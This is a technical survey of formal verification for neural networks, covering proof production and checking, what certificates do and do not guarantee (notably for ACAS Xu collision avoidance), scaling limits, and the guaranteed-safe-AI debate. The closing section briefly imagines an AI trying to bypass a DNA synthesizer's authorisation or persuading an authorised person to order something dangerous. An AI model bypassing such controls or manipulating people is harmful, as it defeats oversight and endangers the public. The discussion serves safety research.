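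A property can have proofs of different lengths. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves this property without any splits. Since f₁ is never negative, b₂ = −2f₁ is at most zero, so y = ReLU(b₂) is zero, which contradicts y ≥ 0.25. Because the step from b₂ to y is not a linear combination, the proof records it as a lemma that cites a rule about ReLUs, and the checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

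### Proofs from Marabou

Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou, whose linear solver uses the simplex algorithm. Simplex adds multiples of equations to each other, so Marabou can find a proof's multipliers by recording what it adds. Marabou can tighten variable bounds thousands of times in a run, and storing a proof for each step would take too much memory. It therefore stores one list of multipliers for each variable's current lower bound and one for its current upper bound, and updates each list when its bound changes.

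The team tested 180 properties of ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Marabou proved 113 of them, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves. The checker rejected 77 leaves, spread across 16 proofs. cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, then confirmed in under 20 seconds per leaf that none of the 77 had a solution. Marabou had therefore reached the right verdict on every leaf, although its arguments for those 77 were wrong.

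Producing proofs added 5.7 percent to the running time on average, and checking them usually took much less time than the search. But the team had switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, and the 5.7 percent probably does not include the resulting slowdown. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) reports that proof production still works with only some of the tool's features.

*PICID* (2025) describes a later version of Marabou that tests each list of multipliers before writing it down. If the test fails, Marabou marks that case for an external solver, which can either repair the proof or show that the verdict was wrong. This version also switches to Alethe, a proof format developed for SMT solvers.

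Many of the facts a verifier derives during its search are unnecessary for the final proof. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* traces which facts each contradiction depends on and deletes the rest. Its best algorithm makes proofs 37 to 82 percent smaller and reduces checking time by 30 to 88 percent, but adds 7 to 20 percent to the running time.

### A checker with its own proof

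Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors or bugs could make it accept a bad proof. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that a checker, unlike a full verifier, is simple enough for researchers to prove correct. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues proved one correct in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Their checker computes with exact numbers and is written in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so the program they proved correct is the same one that checks the proofs.

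By the checker's soundness theorem, if the checker accepts a proof tree, the constraints at its root have no solution. The proof works up from the leaves. At a leaf, valid multipliers rule out any solution. At a split, every solution of the parent's constraints also satisfies the constraints of at least one child, because a ReLU is always either active or inactive. So if neither child has a solution, the parent has none, and the same reasoning applies at every level up to the root.

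The team ran the checker on proofs about a vehicle collision-avoidance network with 137 ReLUs and a robot controller with 32. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Network | Marabou's search | Original checker | Verified checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (276 proofs) | 5.40 | 0.003 | 24.64 |
| Robot controller (180 proofs) | 5.62 | 0.03 | 26.72 |

Both checkers accepted every proof, but the verified one took more than four times as long as the search that produced the proofs. It was roughly 900 to 8,000 times slower than the original checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute this to exact arithmetic and to data structures chosen because they are easy to reason about, so it may be possible to speed it up. The experiment left out the 50 proofs of 5 megabytes or more, which would probably have taken longest to check.

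### A common format for faster verifiers

Marabou's proof format is tied to how Marabou works, and there are faster verifiers. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer designed a format for any verifier that splits on ReLUs, and modified α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to use it. A proof in this format is compact because it lists only which ReLUs are active or inactive at each leaf, without multipliers or weights. The checker reads the weights from the network's own file, builds a mixed-integer program for each leaf and uses Gurobi to confirm that the program has no solution. The checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for each of the two verifiers.

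*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* compares this checker with Marabou's on 400 local robustness properties of 16 networks, which have up to 3,920 neurons and up to 1.7 million parameters. A property counts as solved if the search, the proof and the check together take at most 1,000 seconds.

| Networks | Properties | Marabou and its checker | NeuralSAT and the new checker |
|---|---|---|---|
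| Fully connected | 200 | 69 | 186 |
| Convolutional | 200 | 1 | 177 |

Part of the difference probably comes from the verifiers' searches rather than from the checkers. The new checker confirmed 93.7 to 99.4 percent of the proofs across several configurations of NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN.

The proofs are short because they leave much of the search to the checker. The best configuration of NeuralSAT averaged 95 leaves per proof, and the mixed-integer programs averaged 601 ReLUs that could still be active or inactive. For α,β-CROWN, the averages were 230 leaves and 414 undecided ReLUs. Gurobi therefore has to run its own branch-and-bound search at many leaves.

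This weakens the guarantee, because the checker is only as reliable as Gurobi, which can wrongly report that a problem has no solution. The checker also encodes ReLUs in the same way as MIPVerify, which missed every counterexample in the networks that Zombori and colleagues designed to exploit rounding. This checker might also accept a false proof about such a network. Duong and colleagues suggest using several solvers to guard against errors. A stronger remedy would have the solver return Farkas multipliers, splitting on more ReLUs where necessary, and check them in exact arithmetic. The proofs would be longer, but Gurobi's tolerances could no longer cause a false certificate.

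The new checker protects users against errors in how a verifier computes its bounds. Because it builds its constraints independently, it would probably have exposed the false certificates that auto_LiRPA's pooling bug caused, if it had supported pooling layers.

### Proofs about a smaller network

A proof tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes shortening proofs by simplifying the network first. One part of the proof then shows that the simplified network has the property, and the other shows that this network over-approximates the original, so the property carries over.

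Suppose the next layer contains the sum 2h₁ + 3h₂ − h₃, and both h₁ and h₂ lie in [0, 1], so together they contribute between 0 and 5. The simplified network omits both neurons and computes −h₃ + e, where e may be any number from 0 to 5. Every value of the original sum remains possible, so if no value of e leads to a bad output, the original network is safe. The second part of the proof only has to justify intervals like this one.

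A counterexample in the simplified network may be spurious, so the method restores some detail and tries again. It produces a proof only after a verifier has returned "unsat", so a fast verifier that cannot produce proofs could do most of the searching. Elboher and colleagues describe how to combine Marabou with CORA, which simplifies the networks, but have not measured how much shorter the proofs become.

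### Proofs from dReal

Farkas multipliers apply only to linear constraints, but dReal's proofs also cover networks with tanh and systems whose equations contain sine. When dReal answers "unsat", its search has also produced a tree, but each split divides a box instead of separating the two cases of a ReLU. A checker has to confirm that the boxes at the leaves cover the entire region and that, on each of these boxes, some constraint fails everywhere.

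The refutation of x² + 0.001 = 0 on [−1, 1], for example, needs only one split, at zero, and two leaves. Gao notes that an interactive theorem prover can easily check such proofs. A checker with its own reliable bounds for sine would also catch errors like the one in Ubuntu's sine function.

### Proving the certifier itself correct

Instead of checking each result, one can prove once that the program never issues a false certificate. Desmartin and colleagues consider this close to infeasible for a verifier as complex as Marabou. Such a proof is more practical for Lipschitz certification, which needs only an upper bound on how fast the network's output can change and one comparison for each competing class.

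Tobler and colleagues verified such a certifier in 2025. Their program does the whole calculation in exact fractions, from the Gram iteration to the comparison with the margins. Murray explains that the proof covers the implementation, not just the mathematical method. The guarantee assumes that the network runs in real-number arithmetic.

Murray's own certifier removes that assumption but leaves the Python program unverified. He used the proof assistant Rocq to verify his theory of how rounding affects the network. The proofs build on LAProof, a library of results about floating-point errors, and the only axioms he adds are standard properties of spectral norms. Combining the two approaches would give a verified program whose guarantee covers the deployed network.

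For larger verifiers, a more modest goal is to prove the individual bounding rules. CROWN's upper bound for a ReLU, for example, is the claim that

ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

for every z between a negative l and a positive u. If z is negative, the left side is zero and the right side is not negative. If z is positive, the inequality simplifies to l·(z − u) ≥ 0, which holds because neither factor is positive. One such proof covers every network to which a verifier applies the rule. Marabou also tightens bounds with rules about ReLUs, but Desmartin and colleagues switched off the proofs of these steps when they tested their verified checker. People still write many proofs of this kind by hand, which slows the development of new rules, and researchers are working on automating them.

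A correct rule does not help if the program applies it in the wrong place, as auto_LiRPA did with overlapping pooling windows. Ladner and colleagues describe a less demanding precaution in the verifier ACT, which runs the network on sample inputs and compares the results with its computed bounds. A value outside the bounds reveals an error, but finding none does not prove that the bounds are correct.

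### How AI changes the cost

Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT throughout his project, including to develop the Rocq proofs. He concentrated on checking the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems. This division of labour is sensible because Rocq rejects invalid steps whoever wrote them, but cannot check whether a theorem expresses what its author meant. AI also wrote the Python certifier, and no proof assistant can catch mistakes in that code.

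If AI makes such proofs much easier, Desmartin and colleagues' assessment of full verifiers may no longer hold. But α,β-CROWN would still be difficult to verify, because the proof would have to cover floating-point calculations on graphics processors and the PyTorch software that performs them. In the near term, AI may help more by modifying fast verifiers to produce proofs and by verifying the programs that check those proofs. With a trustworthy checker, it would also matter much less that AI wrote a verifier such as Vibecheck.

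### What the user still has to trust

Each method leaves some software unchecked, and most of the guarantees cover only the real-number network:

| Method | Main software the user must trust | Network covered |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou with its original checker | The C++ checker, Marabou's preprocessing | Real-number |
| Marabou with the verified checker | Imandra, Marabou's preprocessing | Real-number |
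| Duong and colleagues' checker | The Python checker, Gurobi | Real-number |
| Tobler and colleagues' certifier | The tool that checked its proof | Real-number |
| Murray's certifier | Rocq, the Python certifier | Deployed, with standard rounding |

Preprocessing matters because a checker can only confirm that the constraints it receives have no solution. Marabou translates the network into equations and calculates initial bounds on the hidden neurons before it starts producing a proof. If an initial bound is slightly too tight, it may exclude a real counterexample, and the verified checker would then correctly accept a proof about the wrong constraints. A checker could avoid this by reading the network's file itself and recalculating those bounds with outward rounding.

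The program that reads the property can also misread it. VNN-LIB, the standard format for properties, originally had no precise syntax, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different inputs. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers for several programming languages. This makes misreadings less likely, although an error in a shared parser could affect a verifier and its checker in the same way.

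No checker can detect whether the property is the one its author intended. If someone swaps two limits by mistake and writes the input region as x ≥ 1 and x ≤ 0, the region is empty. Every property then holds on it, and a correct verifier can produce a valid proof.

Exact arithmetic in the checker does not account for rounding in the deployed network, which is why Murray could find counterexamples to the certificates produced by Tobler and colleagues' program.

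## What a sound certificate does and does not say about a system

If a verifier has made no errors, a trustworthy checker has accepted its proof, and the proof allows for rounding in the deployed network, then the user knows that every input in the region D produces an output that satisfies condition P. Whether this makes an aircraft or a chatbot safe depends on choices people made before the verifier ran: which network to verify, which inputs to include, which outputs to accept, and how to model the network's surroundings.

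### The parts of the claim

A certificate covers one network with one set of weights, which may be only part of the system. In SafeNLP, a benchmark in the annual verification competition, a language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons assigns the list to one of two classes. Ladner and colleagues explain that the benchmark contains only the small network. A certificate for that network does not rule out errors in Sentence-BERT.

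The region a certificate covers may leave out inputs that matter. SafeNLP builds each region by generating rewordings of a sentence and taking the smallest box that contains their embeddings. A proof covers the entire box, but other rewordings may lie outside it. MetaRoom, a benchmark of indoor photographs, lets the camera shift by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by 0.00025 degrees, far less than a camera on a moving robot shakes.

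The output condition may accept bad outputs. A network that labels every picture near a certain picture of a stop sign "speed limit" is robust there. For the competition's object detector, the condition requires only that at least one box still identifies the object, so the detector can meet it while also reporting objects that do not exist.

Claims about a controller also need a model of the system it controls. The lsnc_relu benchmark of Lyapunov-stable controllers replaces a quadrotor's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate its motion. The 68 properties that tools proved in 2026 therefore concern this model, and someone has to show separately that a real quadrotor behaves enough like it. Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* that precise models of real robots are difficult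 to obtain and may be inaccurate.

### Ten properties of ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Its designers computed a very large table of advisories, then trained 45 small networks that take up about a thousandth of the space. Each network receives the intruder's distance, direction and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which leaves the course unchanged. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network the system uses.

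Katz and colleagues stated ten properties of these networks in 2017 and checked them with Reluplex, an early SMT solver for ReLU networks. Some checks took days and others never finished. Verifiers have since become much faster. The 2026 competition tested four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. Three tools settled every instance within the limit of 116 seconds each. They found that the property holds in 139 instances and fails in 47.

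One of the ten properties requires that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Katz and colleagues formalised this for distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. The two therefore approach each other at roughly 1,900 feet per second or faster. If they are at the same altitude, they meet in less than a second, before the system issues its next advisory. Even a strong turn, at three degrees per second, would come far too late to avoid the collision. A network can satisfy this property on every input in the region without preventing any collisions there.

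Such properties help catch absurd outputs, but all ten concern a single run of one network, and none is about collisions.

### Collisions in the closed loop

Avoiding a collision takes a series of advisories, and each one changes the aircraft's course and therefore the inputs to the next network. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed this closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, looking for encounters that begin with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart and end with them at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart.

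To limit the number of cases, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. They then worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all the unsafe states into small sets. The coarsest grid gave 1,267,200 sets.
2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the grid points there, and keep the states in which they order the turn that leads to the unsafe set.
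4. Repeat until no states remain or one of them is a permitted starting state.

If no chain leads back to a starting state, the system with rounded inputs is safe. If one does, the program replays the encounter with the original networks and no rounding. When the original system avoids the collision, the program tries a finer grid.

The search usually found a collision in the original system within a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into the path. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range.

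The collisions are compatible with all 139 proofs because a proof about one advisory does not determine where a sequence of advisories will take the aircraft. To determine whether a sequence leads to a collision, a verifier also needs the equations of motion and a definition of a collision, which the ten properties do not include.

Bak and Tran's model assumes that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory instantly. The collisions are more convincing because they happen even under these ideal conditions, but proofs of safety are less convincing because they may not hold if there is a sensor error or a slow response.

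They proved that the system with rounded inputs has no collisions if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. At 964.1 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system. The proof does not cover the original networks at any speed unless the deployed system also rounds its inputs. They suggest that this rounding could make certification easier.

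The proof has two other gaps. It checks for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft approaching at 2,400 feet per second could pass through the danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran point to established methods that could extend the analysis to continuous time. Their program also runs the networks without approximation but uses linear programming to decide which grid points to test, so a solver error could cause it to miss a dangerous state.

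Random simulation would have made the system look much safer. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million random encounters when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and 0.07 when their altitudes converged. In the collisions found across all 150 million converging-altitude encounters, the aircraft guided by ACAS Xu never flew faster than 343 feet per second, so the simulations missed cases like the one at 964.1 feet per second.

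### What aviation guidance requires

RTCA published DO-333 in 2011 as the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. DO-333 accepts a method as formal analysis only if the method is sound. False alarms make a method less convenient but do not disqualify it.

DO-333 also requires applicants to justify the soundness of their method and every assumption behind the analysis, including those about the target computer and the range of the data. A certificate for the real-number version of a neural network would not be enough, because applicants would also have to justify the region it covers and show that rounding on the aircraft's hardware cannot invalidate the proof.

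Applying these standards to learned software raises a more basic difficulty. DO-178C calls for developers to trace code to the requirements it implements, but an individual weight in a trained network implements no identifiable requirement. *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023), by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, examines how formal methods could help. Its example is a network that uses sensor readings to estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last.

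Collins also supplied networks of this kind to the verification competition. The properties require that a limited error in some readings not change the estimate too much, that a steady shift in the readings move the estimate in the expected direction, and that readings within certain ranges produce an estimate within a certain range. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 instances, proving 45 and refuting 17. This is a good use of formal verification because engineers could state these requirements without knowing anything about the network.

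In 2019, the standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint effort to write ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for aviation products that use machine learning. Its drafts cover only models that finish learning before they enter service. A certificate for fixed weights suits such models, since it would no longer apply if further learning changed the weights.

### How large a network can be

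How large a network sound methods can handle depends on how strong the claim is. Complete verification, which either proves or disproves a property, works for small networks and some larger ones. The table shows the best results from the 2026 competition.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Properties settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
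| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generators are the largest networks in the table, but only five of their inputs vary, and only within small ranges. VGG16, the largest network in the competition, has 138 million parameters, and some of its 18 properties allow only one pixel to change.

Even networks trained for easy certification can be hard to verify completely. On six such image classifiers, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 properties within 1,000 seconds each. For one classifier, it ran out of time on 14 percent of the properties.

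Transformers are harder to verify because their attention layers are not piecewise linear, so splitting on ReLUs does not make the problem exact. α,β-CROWN certified 123 of 200 properties on vision transformers, but these models have only about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with a simpler one.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to certify the next token predicted by a much larger model, GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor of 2. It certified 40 percent of 50 samples when the numbers that represent the input text could change by up to 0.002. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54 percent, but some of the certificates were false. No false certificates appeared with the larger factor in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model. That is encouraging,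 but a factor chosen because it passed the tests does not make a method sound. Duong, Le and Nguyen, who work on NeuralSAT, are developing ZonoGPT, a way to represent sets of values in large GPT models.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) verifies GPT-2 one layer at a time because verifiers cannot yet handle the full model. It builds the region for each layer from the internal states that individual rewordings of a sentence produce. A certificate therefore covers those states and everything between them, but another rewording might produce a state outside the region. A proof about the whole model would have to carry the set of possible inputs through every earlier layer, and the over-approximation would grow along the way.

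Lipschitz certification scales to the largest networks, such as the image classifiers of Hu and colleagues with up to two billion parameters. But it requires specially designed layers, so it cannot certify an existing language model of the same size. The certified networks are also less accurate. Ordinary classifiers correctly classify more than 80 percent of unperturbed ImageNet images, while the two-billion-parameter design manages 57 percent when trained for a radius of 36/255 and 41 percent when trained for a radius of 1.

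Larger networks may narrow the gap. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making the layers four times as wide raised verified robust accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 percent. Increasing the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not help. Randomized smoothing can also certify large classifiers, but its guarantees are statistical.

### Properties that nobody can write down

The most important safety properties of a language model have no formal specification, so faster verifiers would not be enough to prove that a model is safe. Nobody has a formula that determines exactly whether a text is honest, gives useful help to someone building a weapon, manipulates the user, or does what the user meant. These properties depend on facts about the world, on the reader and on what the reader does next, none of which appear in the model's weights.

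Researchers can verify narrower properties. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) considers whether a model still judges a text to be toxic after words are replaced with synonyms. This property concerns consistency, so a model that consistently misses a certain kind of abuse would satisfy it. A violation is also not always a fault. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's predicted next token in 21 percent of cases, but a different word sometimes calls for a different continuation.

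*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) verifies statements about the probability that text generated from a given prompt has a property that a program can test. It considers only the most likely tokens at each step, to keep the number of possible texts manageable. If those tokens had a combined probability of 99 percent at every step, the 100-token texts made from them would have a combined probability of only about 37 percent. The result therefore applies to a deployed model only if the model chooses its tokens under the same restriction.

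One could define a harmful text as one that a second network, trained as a classifier, labels harmful. This gives the verifier a precise condition, but the certificate then depends on the classifier's labels. A language model could satisfy the condition and still produce harmful texts that the classifier mislabels.

The problem remains when we look inside the model. Interpretability researchers often train a simpler replacement for part of a model, whose active features have labels people can understand. Ladner and Althoff show how slightly rewording a request can change the dominant features from "culture" as in growing a pathogen to "culture" as in a workplace. A safety auditor who relied on those labels would block the original request and allow the reworded one.

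Ladner and Althoff point out that a replacement could keep its active features the same by always switching on the same harmless ones, which would reveal nothing. So besides requiring that the active features stay the same, they bound the difference between the replacement's outputs and those of the part it replaces. Training with verification in mind reduced this bound by about 90 percent for one layer of GPT-2, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proven to survive a rewording. Even a perfect match would show only that the replacement computes the same thing as the model, not that the labels are right or that the model is safe.

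### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) nevertheless argue, in *Provably Safe Systems*, that basing the safety of advanced AI on proofs is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They propose that a very capable AI find the proofs and a simple checker confirm them. They also propose converting what a neural network has learned into ordinary code, which is easier to verify, and building hardware that runs only code that has a valid proof.

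*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader framework with a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system affects its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm without ruling harm out. In Bak and Tran's analysis, the equations of motion are the world model, the 500-foot limit is the specification, and the backward search is the verifier.

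Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world can be no better than the model behind it. He doubts that adequate models are possible for the threats people worry about most. For example, to prove that a DNA synthesis machine will never make anything dangerous, one would have to predict what the molecules do in a human body. Such a proof would also need accurate data about the current state of the world. Its recipient could not check it by computer alone, because someone would have to inspect the physical system to confirm that it matches the proof's description of it.

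Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered critics in 2025 in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Defenders of the approach accept that its guarantees are relative to a model, but reply that a useful model need not be complete. It can be conservative, allowing for everything that might happen without predicting what will. This is a good answer to the demand for perfect prediction, and it is how over-approximation works inside a verifier.

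An assumption can be too cautious to allow a useful proof, as the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu shows. The cautious assumption about an intruder aircraft is that it may manoeuvre in any way. Bak and Tran observe that the system is then clearly unsafe, because a faster aircraft can force a collision. The same would be true of any avoidance system. A useful proof therefore has to exclude some of the intruder's possible behaviour, and the guarantee fails if a real intruder does what the model excludes. Deciding what to exclude is much harder for an AI system that talks to millions of people.

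Dickson also doubted that AI would remove these obstacles in time to help. That now looks too pessimistic about the proofs themselves, since Murray, for example, developed his machine-checked proofs about rounding with AI tools. Making proofs easier to produce makes the proposal more practical wherever a good model already exists, such as for a cryptographic library, a chip design or a controller with well-understood dynamics. But easier proofs do not provide a model of what a molecule will do in the body, or of which sentences will mislead a reader.

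The two sides are therefore closer on narrow systems than their titles suggest. They mainly disagree about whether enough of the danger from advanced AI passes through points that people can model. Proving that a DNA synthesis machine never accepts an order without a valid authorisation requires a model of the machine's software and hardware, but not of biology. Such a machine would block an AI that tried to bypass the authorisation, but not one that persuaded an authorised person to place the order.
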